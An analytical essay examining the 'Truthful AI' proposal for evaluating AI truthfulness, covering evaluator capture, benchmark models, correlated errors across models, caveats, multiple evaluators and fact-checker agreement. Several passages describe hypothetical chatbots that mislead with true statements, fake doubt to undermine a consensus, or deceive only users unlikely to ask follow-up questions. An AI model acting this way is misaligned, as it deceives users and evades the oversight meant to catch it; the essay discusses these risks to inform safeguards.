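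The value of a can also change which of two chatbots looks worse. Suppose one chatbot makes nine perfectly accurate statements and tells one complete lie, and another makes ten statements that each score 0.85 for accuracy. With a at 1, the first has an average penalty of 0.10 and the second 0.15, so the second looks worse. With a at 3, the first still averages 0.10, but the second's average falls to about 0.003.

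The authors propose the formula for comparing systems. A regulator could also use it to set fines, which would fit the authors' view that penalties should rise sharply with severity. A chatbot's overconfident claim about minimum wages would then bring only a small fine, even if it broke the standard. This would make evaluators' honest mistakes less damaging, but it wouldn't help if they deliberately scored an opinion they disliked as an obvious falsehood.

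### What a captured evaluator could do

In the earlier example, a government has raised the minimum wage and appointed evaluators who share its views. A chatbot tells a shopkeeper that the increase will lead to job losses. Impartial evaluators might score this claim at 0.55, but the government's appointees score it at 0.05. That is below the threshold of 0.2, which was supposed to be low enough to keep evaluators out of such disputes.

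A violation requires both scores to fall below the threshold, so there would be none if the benchmark AI gave the statement 0.52. But the appointees train the benchmark to approximate their scores, and once it has learned from enough of them, it may give 0.08. The statement would then count as a negligent falsehood. With a = 3, the severity formula rates it at about 0.86, not far below the claim that the Earth is flat.

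The second score gives more protection if its mistakes are independent of the evaluators' mistakes. Suppose that evaluators wrongly give low scores to 10% of the true statements in some field, and that the benchmark does the same. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of true statements will get low scores from both, and the rest will be safe from penalty. If the benchmark has learned to copy the evaluators' mistakes exactly, the figure is 10%, and the benchmark prevents no wrongful penalties.

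In fairness, Evans and colleagues introduce the benchmark to excuse systems that could not have known better, not to correct the evaluators. The variety of methods they recommend should also reduce mistakes that come from any one design, but it would not remove a bias in the scores from which all the designs learn. The results of a benchmark trained before the appointments would differ from the new evaluators' judgements for a while, which could alert outsiders. But Evans and colleagues want to improve the benchmark through continuous updates, and each update would give the appointees another chance to make it match their own judgements.

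A benchmark could acquire a political leaning even without a captured evaluator. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score text and help developers train other AI, on several popular truthfulness datasets. The resulting models tended to lean to the political left. The researchers found a similar leaning, stronger in larger models, in existing open-source reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. A benchmark AI would also learn to score statements from examples. The finding does not establish how such a leaning would affect verdicts on particular claims, or how much of it came from the truthfulness data. But it does suggest that evaluators should test a benchmark for political bias even if they trust the people who supplied its training scores.

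Depending on how the standard is written, the allowance for caveats could protect the chatbot better than the benchmark does. If caveats help only by raising the accuracy score, the same appointees decide how much to raise it, and they can score a carefully qualified prediction of job losses at 0.15. If the standard instead exempts qualified opinions regardless of their scores, the appointees would have to break or reinterpret a written rule to punish one, which would be the warning sign the authors describe.

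### Comparing a statement with what rival systems say

Evans and colleagues also describe a way to establish negligence without a benchmark AI. The evaluators put other AI systems with similar purposes in as similar a situation as possible and examine their responses. The hat chatbot's claim about ultraviolet light is negligent if almost all other systems in the same field would make significantly more truthful claims about the hats, and "I don't know" counts as more truthful. An advantage is that evaluators may find it easier to compare two statements than to score thousands of separate ones consistently.

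The comparison fails in a new field with few other systems, or in a market that one type of system dominates. It also fails if every sales chatbot has the same reason to exaggerate, because they may all make the same false claim. The evaluators could build their own comparison system, but the authors expect this to be expensive across many fields. It would also let the evaluators set the standard again.

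The method makes capture harder as long as several companies build their systems independently. If half of all chatbots tell shopkeepers that a higher minimum wage may cost jobs, the government's appointees will struggle to show that almost all chatbots give a better answer. But the appointees still decide which answer counts as better. And once developers have trained their systems to comply with early rulings, a chatbot could look negligent because it is the only one still predicting job losses.

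Even without pressure from a regulator, different companies' systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so rivals may become less useful as a check on each other as AI improves.

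Newer studies also find that different AI models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests AI systems on legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer.

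Those last figures illustrate a danger in treating disagreement with rivals as a sign of negligence. If only one system gave the right answer, it would look worse than the majority that gave the wrong one. It would be penalised only if the evaluators also thought it was wrong, but that could easily happen where human experts share the majority's mistake. A false statement that most systems make would go unpenalised, as an error nobody could be expected to avoid. None of these studies tested disputed political claims. Developers may handle such claims differently, so rival systems could disagree more about minimum wages than about exam questions.

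Shared errors are a problem for a benchmark AI too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it could not credit right answers to questions it had got wrong. A benchmark AI with the same fault would be most lenient towards common misconceptions and strictest with systems more accurate than itself.

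### Too many caveats, or caveats that mislead

Evans and colleagues admit that one drawback of allowing qualified opinion is that developers might surround every statement with caveats, much as companies publish long terms of service that hardly any customers read. They expect users to resist this, because people see terms of service once but would see the caveats in every conversation and find them very irritating. Users who want reliable information would also have reason to prefer a system that uses caveats sparingly, because its plain statements must be closer to the truth to pass evaluation, and an occasional caveat can show which claims are unusually uncertain.

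This is plausible for commercial chatbots, but a developer facing heavy penalties might still choose to annoy its users rather than risk being penalised. Some evidence also suggests that repeated warnings lose their effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers on AI, financial and medical information, participants rated the disclaimers as almost equally influential in all three fields. The AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce trust. Some responses suggested that people who knew AI products well treated warnings at the top of the screen as routine background text. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased confidence in what it said.

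A caveat that almost every scientist disagrees with a claim gives the reader a specific reason to doubt it, and may work better than a general warning that the AI system may be inaccurate. But if users take any admission of uncertainty as a sign of honesty, a caveat could make a false claim more persuasive while also protecting it from a penalty.

That makes the other drawback harder to deal with. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that expressing doubt may not protect some users from highly skilled deception. A chatbot could add the required doubts and still choose the examples, tone and timing most likely to convince a particular person. They suggest that the standard might require AI systems to state the consensus whenever they contradict it.

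A critic of the paper described a case that this requirement would not cover. Suppose a chatbot known for its medical knowledge tells a patient that the consensus is that a vaccine is safe, but that it has no idea whether this is true. The patient may conclude that an expert would express such doubt only if something were wrong with the consensus. The chatbot could therefore turn the patient against the vaccine even though it reported the majority view correctly and made no confident claim. A test of honesty might expose the problem if the chatbot is faking its doubt, but the accuracy scores would not.

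Requiring a statement of the consensus would also make the evaluator decide whether a consensus exists, who belongs to it and how a chatbot must describe it. These decisions are easy for the shape of the Earth. Outsiders could check the evaluator's account of the consensus on minimum wages against surveys of economists. But if no such survey exists for a subject, a captured evaluator could declare its own view the consensus and make every dissenting chatbot repeat it.

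## The authors' reply on accountability: published evidence, revisable rulings and several evaluators

A narrow rule gives little protection if the people who apply it can redefine its terms. Evans and colleagues therefore also propose limits on how an evaluator reaches its verdicts and how long those verdicts last, so that other people can find and undo its mistakes.

### Evidence and published reasons

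Under these proposals, a developer may defend its system with evidence. If someone complains about the chatbot that warned a shopkeeper of job losses, its developer could submit payroll studies from places that had raised the minimum wage. The evaluator would then have less excuse for ruling without considering the research, or on the complainant's word alone.

This helps only if the developer wants to win. A columnist accused of a falsehood has her reputation to defend, but a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions has no attachment to one answer about wages, and may find it cheaper to retrain the system than to hire economists. The shopkeeper loses a warning that may have been correct, but isn't a party to the case. An evaluator could therefore issue many rulings against one side of a debate without anyone contesting them. Letting researchers and users submit evidence would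 make this less likely, though it would also slow every case down.

The evaluator would also publish its reasoning, so that outsiders could see why it had penalised one chatbot and cleared another. Economists might then notice that it had ignored a well-known study, or had demanded stronger evidence for a claim of job losses than for the opposite claim.

But when there are serious studies on both sides, a skilled writer can produce a respectable opinion for either verdict. Bias is easier to see across many cases. Suppose an evaluator upholds 40 of 100 complaints about chatbots that predicted job losses, and 5 of 100 about chatbots that ruled them out. Each of the 45 opinions may look reasonable, but the difference between the totals needs explaining. The evaluator may still be unbiased, because the first group of chatbots may have stated their case more recklessly. To find out, outsiders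 would need the evaluator's reasons for dismissing complaints as well as for upholding them. To correct any bias, they would also need a court, newspaper or legislature willing to act, and a government strong enough to capture the evaluator may have weakened those institutions too.

### Rulings that can change

Evans and colleagues want rulings to be provisional and based on evidence instead of precedent, so that old rulings don't become entrenched. This would also stop rulings by a few friendly appointees from becoming settled law, because the next panel would look at the wage studies for itself.

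Courts, however, have good reasons to follow precedent. A developer needs to know in advance what its chatbot may say, and if every panel starts afresh, a sentence that was acceptable last year may bring a fine this year. Each new government could also change the verdicts more easily by changing the panel. In the earlier example, an evaluator had a 5% chance of capture and a 45% chance of recovery in each round of appointments, and spent a tenth of its time captured. If abandoning precedent doubled both chances, that share would stay the same, but the average spell of capture would last about one round instead of two. Shorter spells would be an improvement because developers would have less time to build the skewed verdicts into their systems.

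Past rulings can also influence new ones after losing their formal authority, because a panel that considers itself free to decide afresh may still consult AI systems that learned from the old rulings.

Penalties should also be reversible, so that an evaluator can correct a mistake when new evidence appears. A fine is easy to refund, but if the refund takes three years, chatbots may have told shopkeepers nothing about job losses in that time, and a small developer may have gone out of business. The refund also does not compensate users who missed the information. Officials may also hesitate to reopen a case when a refund would draw attention to their error.

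Provisional rulings partly satisfy Rauch's rule that no one gets the final say, since anyone with new evidence can try to overturn them, but they still break his rule against personal authority. Allowing caveats helps here, because if a chatbot may report a ruling and add that it disagrees, the ruling limits how confidently the chatbot speaks but users can still judge the dispute for themselves.

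### Cheap checks with juries above them

Because no panel could read everything that chatbots say, Evans and colleagues suggest using expensive methods, such as juries or expert panels, to check cheaper ones. For example, an automated system might judge most statements while a panel rechecked some of its verdicts. This would keep costs down while letting the panel notice if the system became less accurate.

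The result depends heavily on which verdicts the panel rechecks. Suppose an automated evaluator issues a million verdicts a year and the panel rechecks 1,000 of them at random. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, the sample will contain about 50 errors, enough for a good estimate of the overall error rate. But if only 500 of the million verdicts concern minimum wages, the sample will contain an average of 0.5 verdicts on that subject. The evaluator could get all 500 wrong and raise its overall error rate by only 0.05 percentage points. To detect such errors, the panel would have to sample controversial subjects much more heavily, and someone would have to choose those subjects.

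Someone must also choose the panel. A government can fill an expert panel with economists who share its views. A jury drawn at random from the population would be harder for it to influence, but the jurors would know less about economics and would depend on whoever explained the studies to them.

Evans expects AI systems to increasingly evaluate other AI systems. He accepts that this would not remove human bias, but thinks it might make avoiding capture a somewhat different problem from the one universities face. One difference is that outsiders could test an automated evaluator far more thoroughly than a jury. They could check it for bias with thousands of matching claims from both sides, whereas jurors would soon notice they were being tested. Critics would need access to the evaluator to do this, and anyone who had captured it would have reason to refuse.

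Later research suggests another way the cheap methods could go wrong. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which Evans co-wrote, found that one language model can pass behavioural traits to another through training data that shows no obvious sign of them. The effect appeared when both models derived from the same original model. The experiments did not involve truth evaluators, but they give a reason to be cautious about training a new automated evaluator on an old one's output, because a bias might survive even if reviewers had deleted every ruling that looked biased.

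### Separate testers and small trials

Evans and colleagues treat certification and adjudication as separate functions, and there is a good argument for giving them to separate organisations. A body that has certified a chatbot has a reason to dismiss customers' complaints about plain falsehoods, because upholding them would make the body look careless. An independent adjudicator doesn't have that incentive, and its rulings can show that the certifier's tests are too easy.

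Separating the certifier from the adjudicator protects less against political bias than against the wish to avoid embarrassment. The same minister may appoint the heads of both bodies. Even if different people appoint them, a certifier wants its certificates to survive later complaints, so it will probably test for whatever the adjudicator has been penalising. The two bodies could then agree about minimum wages because one is copying the other, and outsiders might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

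They also recommend small trials before anyone adopts a standard widely. A trial could show that evaluators contradict one another, that complaints take years to resolve or that developers respond by making their chatbots refuse too many questions. A bad procedure is much easier to abandon when it covers a few systems than when a whole industry has adapted to it.

However, a small trial is a poor test of resistance to capture. Politicians have little reason to interfere with a pilot scheme for retail chatbots, so a perfect record would be almost no evidence of how the same evaluator would behave during an election. Including politically disputed claims and mirror-image complaints from both sides would test the evaluators' own bias, but outsiders would apply pressure only once the verdicts affected enough people to be worth controlling.

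### More evaluators, and more chances of capture

Another safeguard is to have several bodies judge the same kinds of statement, so that no single one controls what AI systems may say. Evans and colleagues think this could also help the system respond quickly to new evidence, but they note that having more bodies increases the risk that some group captures at least one of them.

How much this matters depends on what one captured evaluator can do. Suppose there are five evaluators, each with an independent 10% chance of being captured.

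| Rule for combining verdicts | Captured bodies needed to impose a penalty | Chance that enough are captured |
|---|---|---|
| Any one evaluator can penalise | 1 | about 41% |
| A majority must agree | 3 | about 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 5 | 0.001% |

With a single evaluator, the chance would be 10%. Five evaluators are therefore much worse than one if each can impose penalties alone, and much better if most of them must agree. Rules that require more agreement also let more falsehoods through. If penalties required unanimity, a company that captured one evaluator could protect its chatbot from every complaint.

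The figures also depend on the evaluators being independent. If one government appoints all five, it may capture all of them at once, and the chance remains close to 10% under every rule. Five panels that rely on the same automated evaluator would have a similar problem because they would share its mistakes.

A further difficulty is that a developer who needs a certificate from only one of five bodies can apply to the least demanding. Bodies that earn fees from developers may then lower their standards to attract them. The certificates would then mean very little to users, though this would be an ordinary commercial failure rather than a Ministry of Truth.

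### Wikipedia, software and prediction markets

As an alternative to many separate bodies, Evans and colleagues suggest decentralised ones, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets. These depend on large numbers of people who may live far apart and be hard to identify. Anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten them would first have to find them. (Anonymity can help an attacker too, because a single organisation can run many accounts.)

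In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract pays $1 when unemployment exceeds 6% next year and trades at 30 cents, that price implies a chance of roughly 30%. An evaluator could compare that figure with the probability a chatbot gives. Traders who let politics distort their judgment lose money to those who don't, at least while the market is large enough to attract both.

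A critic who commented on the paper's online summary found this part too optimistic. The critic argued that open-source projects and prediction markets work on subjects where feedback is clear and fairly quick. A market cannot settle what causes unequal outcomes between two groups, because no event in the next year will reveal the answer. The critic also mentioned widespread complaints of left-wing bias in Wikipedia and academia, and thought that outside the subjects with quick feedback, people know very little about how to protect any evaluator, decentralised or not, from capture.

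In the minimum wage example, traders could bet on whether restaurants would employ fewer people a year after an increase, but not easily on whether the increase was the cause, because employment might have fallen anyway. Someone would also have to settle the bets, probably using official statistics, so the government would still supply the facts that decide them.

One of the paper's authors accepted most of these criticisms, and particularly liked the boundary between areas where decentralised methods have a good record and areas where they don't. The author said the original passage was literally correct but may have implied too much, and that it relied heavily on the word "might", which it used twice. The author partly defended academia, saying that at least some disciplines seem to do fairly well at finding the truth about complex subjects, despite complaints of political bias.

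Later evidence on Wikipedia supports a mild version of the criticism. Rozado's (2024) report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, examined how Wikipedia articles use 1,628 politically charged terms, including the names of presidents, judges and members of Congress. It found a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. According to Bayer's (2024) *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, in a newsletter on Wikipedia research, the study also found that articles linked terms suggesting a right-wing position more often with anger and disgust.

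Accurate articles can still differ in sentiment, though. An article about a politician convicted of fraud will sound negative even if every sentence is true, and one party may have had more scandals than another. Evans's proposed measure of capture is the percentage of answers that are wrong because of bias, so someone would have to check the statements themselves. Rozado's result is a reason to suspect bias in Wikipedia's political articles, though not in its articles about chemistry, and it doesn't measure how many false verdicts a similar evaluator would give.

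A decentralised evaluator can also inherit bias from its sources. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia* explains that Wikipedia's volunteers may cite only material that others have published, so its coverage inevitably reflects the biases of the media, universities and other institutions it draws on. An attacker who influenced enough of those institutions could bias Wikipedia without recruiting any editors. The rule still lets readers follow a citation and judge the source for themselves.

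### Opt-in standards and ideological camps

Another reader of the online summary suggested having evaluators that represent the whole range of human beliefs. A certificate would then mean only that a system's answers matched a particular evaluator's views, and users could compare certificates to see which views the system reflected. There would be no shared verdict on disputed questions, but users would know which evaluator had made each judgment.

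Another commenter worried that this would split the internet into rival regimes of censorship and propaganda, which was perhaps better than one regime but worse than none. Evans replied that standards could be "opt-in", so that people could decide whether to adopt one for their AI systems and, if they did, choose between competing evaluators.

This is probably the best answer to the Ministry of Truth comparison, because nobody has to obey the verdicts. An evaluator that started to favour the government's view on wages would lose any customers who disliked the bias. But the people who most need restraining can opt out, and the hat seller will not volunteer for a truthfulness test unless customers have learned to distrust sellers without a certificate.

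Daniel Kokotajlo replied that people would sort themselves into ideological camps even if governments stayed out of it. Being able to switch evaluators protects people from a captured one, but an accurate evaluator that declared one camp's favourite claims false would also lose its customers in that camp. Competition could therefore reward evaluators for agreeing with their audience.

The online encyclopedia Grokipedia is a possible early example. Elon Musk presented it as a response to what he regards as Wikipedia's political and ideological bias, and promised that his company's chatbot, Grok, would produce and verify more accurate articles. The article from Trinity College Dublin accepts that Wikipedia is biased but predicts that the alternative will be no better. The dispute over Wikipedia's bias led to a rival encyclopedia instead of an agreed correction. However, neither encyclopedia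 is a certifier, and their existence does not prove that readers choose between them by party.

Competition of this kind would do the least harm where left and right agree. Evaluators from each side could give opposite verdicts on minimum wages and still both fail a chatbot that said the Earth was flat. An opt-in system might therefore reduce plain falsehoods without helping to settle political disputes, which is close to what Evans and colleagues want from a narrow standard.

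The commenter who feared rival regimes proposed instead to ban or regulate AI systems that developers optimise to persuade people, especially on controversial subjects. A regulator could then examine how a company trained its chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot's statements were true. But companies rarely need to make persuasion an explicit goal. A system trained to increase sales or win users' approval may learn to persuade users because doing so helps it achieve that goal.

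### If some rules are coming anyway

In the *AMA on Truthful AI*, held on 26 and 27 October 2021, one author doubted that having no evaluator would remain an option. If AI systems repeatedly deceived people in new ways, such as with falsehoods tailored to each person, the author expected technology companies or governments to respond with some kind of regulation, especially if existing laws on human deception proved hard to apply. Opponents could accept that each safeguard helps a little and still prefer to have no evaluator, but on this view the useful comparison is between rules thought out in advance and rules written in a hurry after a scandal.

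The authors had no finished law to propose. One hoped to reach researchers who would build on the paper and later advise politicians and company heads, who were not its main audience. Another could not yet name a regulation worth supporting and thought people first needed to learn more about how to build and recognise truthful AI. In the introduction to one online version of the summary by Evans and colleagues, the writer suggested that there might be a limited "window of opportunity" to set standards for AI systems that use language.

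One participant in the *AMA on Truthful AI* cited the European Union's draft AI Act as evidence that regulation was already under way. The draft banned systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, and required systems to make clear to people that they were dealing with an AI. The EU kept both provisions in the law it adopted in 2024, and extended the ban to deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. Neither provision creates an office to rule on whether what chatbots say is true. The same participant had cautioned that regulating AI in general need not include regulating its truthfulness, and Europe's example supports this.

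The United States and China have since written rules that concern the accuracy of AI output, so the prediction that rules would come was broadly right. It is less certain that forethought improves such rules. A government that wants accurate chatbots can adopt the appeals and published reasons from *Truthful AI*, but one that wants obedient chatbots can use the word "truthful" and leave out those safeguards. The argument that rules will come anyway is therefore a good reason to study them, but not to support a particular official standard before seeing who would run it.

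### A legal duty on the companies

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute propose a related measure, a legal duty to tell the truth for companies that provide language models. It would be broader than the duties they find in existing European law, which are limited and mostly confined to particular sectors. They are concerned about "careless speech", answers that sound plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be small, but they fear that together the errors will gradually degrade shared knowledge and make it more uniform.

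Like the negligence standard in *Truthful AI*, this duty would not require proof of intent to deceive. The main difference is that *Truthful AI* would judge whether a particular statement was a negligent falsehood, while Wachter and her co-authors would require the company to reduce careless speech and bring its models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

Several parties would then share in deciding what is true. The company would decide first, when it chose its training data and corrected its model's answers. The public could influence those choices through the open processes. If someone accused the company of breaking its duty, a regulator or court would probably have the last word. That body could often avoid the disputed question by asking whether the company had tested its model, shown its sources and responded to complaints. But suppose the company says 3% of its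 chatbot's answers about wages are wrong and its accuser says 30%, because they marked the same answers differently. The regulator or court would have to decide whose marking to accept, and would face the same problem as an adjudicator.

Through democratic participation, the public can reasonably decide which errors matter most or how cautious a medical chatbot should be. But a vote cannot settle factual questions, such as what a hat blocks. On minimum wages, it would produce the majority's opinion, which is what the critic who used the example of leeches feared.

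One precedent that Wachter and her co-authors use is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google could be liable for search suggestions linking a businessman's name with fraud and Scientology. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but it had to act once it learned that one violated someone's rights. A court can decide a case like this without becoming a general arbiter of truth, because a particular person has been harmed and knows a good deal about the facts. A misleading answer about unemployment may affect millions of people slightly, and none of them would have as distinct an injury or know as much about the facts as the businessman did.

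## Whether evaluators can keep to plain falsehoods

A standard that penalises only plain falsehoods permits opinion, but it also permits most other ways of misleading people. A speaker can deceive with accurate statistics, real quotations and the omission of a crucial fact. Evaluators who ignore these methods may miss most deception, but to penalise them they have to decide which omissions matter and what impression a fair account would have given. People with different politics will decide differently. The narrow standard therefore answers the Ministry of Truth objection well only if plain falsehoods do much of the harm and evaluators can recognise them without taking sides.

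### Misleading people with true statements

In *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends his earlier essay "The Media Very Rarely Lies". He accepts that news media often deceive people, but argues that both fringe and respectable outlets seldom make up facts. Instead, he says, they report the true facts that suit them and leave out others that would change readers' conclusions.

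Readers had sent Alexander counterexamples, including a claim by the conspiracy website Infowars that nobody died in the Sandy Hook school shooting. The article he examines relied on an FBI crime report that listed no murders in the town that year. The report is real, but it omitted the shooting because the state police had investigated it and the FBI compiled its figures from local police reports. Another article described a poll, also real, in which 7.9% of people reported a death in their household from a COVID vaccine and only 3.5% reported one from COVID. Alexander thinks people misunderstood the question, because millions of vaccine deaths would have been impossible to hide, but he admits that his explanation is weak.

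Alexander concludes that nobody can ban misinformation mechanically, because a censor has to judge which facts are relevant and which studies are sound. For example, he rejects the theory that the Sandy Hook shooting was faked because he thinks a faked shooting is far less likely than an odd gap in the FBI's figures. He calls this judgement obviously correct but still a judgement, and he thinks such judgements are much easier to corrupt than people imagine when they propose to ban false statements.

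Alexander's examples come from readers' suggestions and his own searches, so they don't show what share of deception uses only true statements. His test is also lenient, since a news source passes if somebody else invented the falsehood. Under the stricter standard that Evans and colleagues propose, a chatbot that said in its own voice that nobody died at Sandy Hook would be stating a negligent falsehood, whatever report it cited. The hoax claim also led to a $965 million defamation verdict, which one of Alexander's readers mentioned. But a chatbot could still quote the crime report and add nothing else, or report accurately that a senator alleges election fraud, as Fox News did in another of Alexander's examples.

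An AI system could exploit this gap, according to the critic who compared a narrow standard to a chess program that may not checkmate with its queen. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that UVB is the only harmful kind of ultraviolet light. The hat chatbot detects her mistake and tells her, truthfully, that the hat blocks UVB. She concludes that it blocks all harmful ultraviolet light, which would have been a negligent falsehood if the chatbot had said it. Several AI systems could also make statements that are acceptable individually but together lead to a false conclusion, so that no single system is answerable for it.

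### Asking the chatbot follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues' answer is truthfulness amplification, which means asking follow-up questions that force a misleading chatbot to admit the truth, refuse to answer or tell a plain lie. Unlike the reader of a misleading article, a chatbot's user can ask it whether anyone died at Sandy Hook, or whether a day of independent research would significantly change her mind.

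That works best when the false impression can be turned into a factual question. This is harder when the dispute is over whether a chatbot has described the evidence on minimum wages fairly. Evans and colleagues imagine a firm called the AI Auditors, which judges whether conversations were misleading and publishes its verdicts. The user asks the chatbot whether the auditors would object to the last three minutes of conversation. If the firm has a long public record, the right answer is clear and giving the wrong one is a negligent falsehood. The evaluator can then punish a false answer about the auditors without deciding for itself what counts as misleading.

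The auditors, however, must decide which omissions matter, and a user who distrusts their politics will not care whether they would approve. As long as the auditing firm is private, she can ask whether a rival firm would approve instead, and nobody has to obey either. But if a government required every chatbot to satisfy one firm, that firm would become an arbiter with more discretion than the narrow standard was supposed to allow.

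Evaluators could also ask the follow-up questions themselves, before deployment. Evans and colleagues doubt that any system can avoid every negligent falsehood, since current AI behaves erratically on some inputs. They suggest a weaker requirement: a system should never lie to conceal an earlier mistake. An automated questioner would challenge the system on each false answer, and the system would pass if it revised the answer when shown contrary evidence and did not defend it with further falsehoods.

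After deployment, catching a misleading chatbot depends largely on users asking searching questions, though only some of them need to. If one conversation in a thousand includes such a question, a chatbot that misleads people in a million conversations will get about a thousand of them, and a few proven lies could bring heavy penalties. The same critic accepts that a low rate of detection might be enough if penalties were high, but worries more about a chatbot that has a lot of information about its users. The standard cannot require a system to avoid misleading a person it has little information about, because no system could do that reliably. With enough information, however, a system can predict who will ask and mislead only the people who won't. Evaluators could search the records of conversations in which nobody asked, but they would find mostly true statements and would again have to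 judge whether those statements had misled anyone.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Even if a narrow standard catches enough deception to be worthwhile, evaluators still have to agree on what is plainly false. Journalistic fact-checkers already do similar work, and several researchers have compared their verdicts.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker with PolitiFact, another American fact-checking organisation, on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Only one statement in ten had been through both. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put the agreement between their ratings at 0.52 on a measure called Cohen's kappa, and described this as much lower than social scientists accept when two people classify the same material.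 Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two fact-checkers would agree on 50% of statements by chance and actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52. The published version reports more favorable results for the fact-checkers. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and falsehoods, but less on statements in between.

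Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable result with a larger sample. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Using software that compared the wording of claims, they found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521 (69.6%). They checked the other 228 by hand and found only one real contradiction.

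| Reason for the different ratings | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes uses more categories | 98 | Snopes has ratings such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned" |
| The articles had a different focus | 59 | Snopes rated a claimed 21% pay rise for Congress false; PolitiFact rated it mostly false because office budgets had risen |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | Snopes confirmed that five people died in the Capitol riot; PolitiFact rejected a claim that only one died that day |
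| The articles appeared at different times | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX and a COVID vaccine unproven; three days later PolitiFact called it false |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 | They disagreed about whom Ben Carson, a Republican politician, meant by "anyone" in a sentence on voter fraud |

Lim reaches a different conclusion from Lee and colleagues partly because they count different things. A pair of ratings such as "false" and "mostly false" lowers agreement when ratings must match exactly, but it is not a contradiction. Without the 57 pairs that were not the same claim, the ratings were identical in about 75% of cases (521 of 692), and some of the rest differ only because Snopes has more labels. The material was also different. The politicians in Lim's study often chose ambiguous words, whereas many internet rumours are simply true or false.

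Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) made another comparison in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. *The Washington Post* had tried to log every false or misleading claim Donald Trump made as president, and its database contained 30,573. The researchers took 513 of his statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77.4% of them in the database. The two organisations agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were and almost completely on whether they were deceptive at all. The second finding is less impressive than it sounds, because the database held only statements that the *Post* had already judged false or misleading. In further comparisons, including one covering Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, Markowitz and colleagues found no sign that ideology explained the differences.

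Together these studies give some support to a standard limited to severe falsehoods, because fact-checkers mostly agree at the ends of the scale and disagree about degrees. Two evaluators who rated the claim about the congressional pay rise "false" and "mostly false" would probably both penalise a chatbot for asserting it.

But fact-checkers choose what to check. PolitiFact looks for verifiable facts and avoids opinions, so its archive leaves out many of the statements that objectors worry about. An adjudicator would have to address whatever people complained about, even if only to decide that it was a matter of opinion. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study by Marietta and co-authors (2015) that started from disputed subjects. It found that three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and that only PolitiFact had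 assessed the influence of racism.

Evaluators can also agree because one copied another or because they share assumptions. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited one Snopes had published three days earlier. Citing earlier coverage is normal journalism, but it makes the two verdicts less independent than separate investigations would be.

### Reading one sentence strictly and another loosely

An evaluator can also be biased without getting any fact wrong, because it must first decide what a sentence means. One reader of the paper's online summary accused PolitiFact of this. Trump had said that there were no guns "whatsoever" at an event, and Biden had said that some people "cannot" spread the coronavirus. Both claims were literally false because there were a few exceptions, but both could be read loosely to mean that exceptions were rare. According to this reader, PolitiFact took Trump literally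 and called his claim false, but took Biden loosely and found only exaggeration. The reader could see a case for either approach, but objected to using a different one for each president.

A defender of the proposal replied that more precise rules of interpretation could remove much of this discretion. The defender would have given Biden a medium penalty and Trump a slightly larger one, because "whatsoever" is the opposite of a caveat and stresses that the speaker is being literal. The reply was that "cannot" is the stronger word, since it claims that something is impossible. For example, someone who says she will not go to Liverpool this year is probably right, but she would probably be wrong to say she cannot go. The defender thought that "cannot spread it to you" might be short for "cannot in most cases".

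Both people reasoned carefully about the same two sentences and still disagreed about which was worse. For ambiguous statements, Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each reading by how many listeners would adopt it. That would settle the disagreement only if someone knew the weights. Suppose the strict reading of a sentence scores 0.05 for accuracy and the loose reading scores 0.9. If half of listeners take it strictly, the combined score is 0.475, which is above a threshold of 0.2. If nine in ten take it strictly, the score is 0.135, and the statement counts as false enough to penalise.

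Surveys could supply the weights, and the evaluator could hide the speaker's name from the people who apply them. It is easier to hide which chatbot made a statement than which president did. Hiding names should prevent the crudest favouritism, but people could still tell which political side a claim about wages or vaccines helps.

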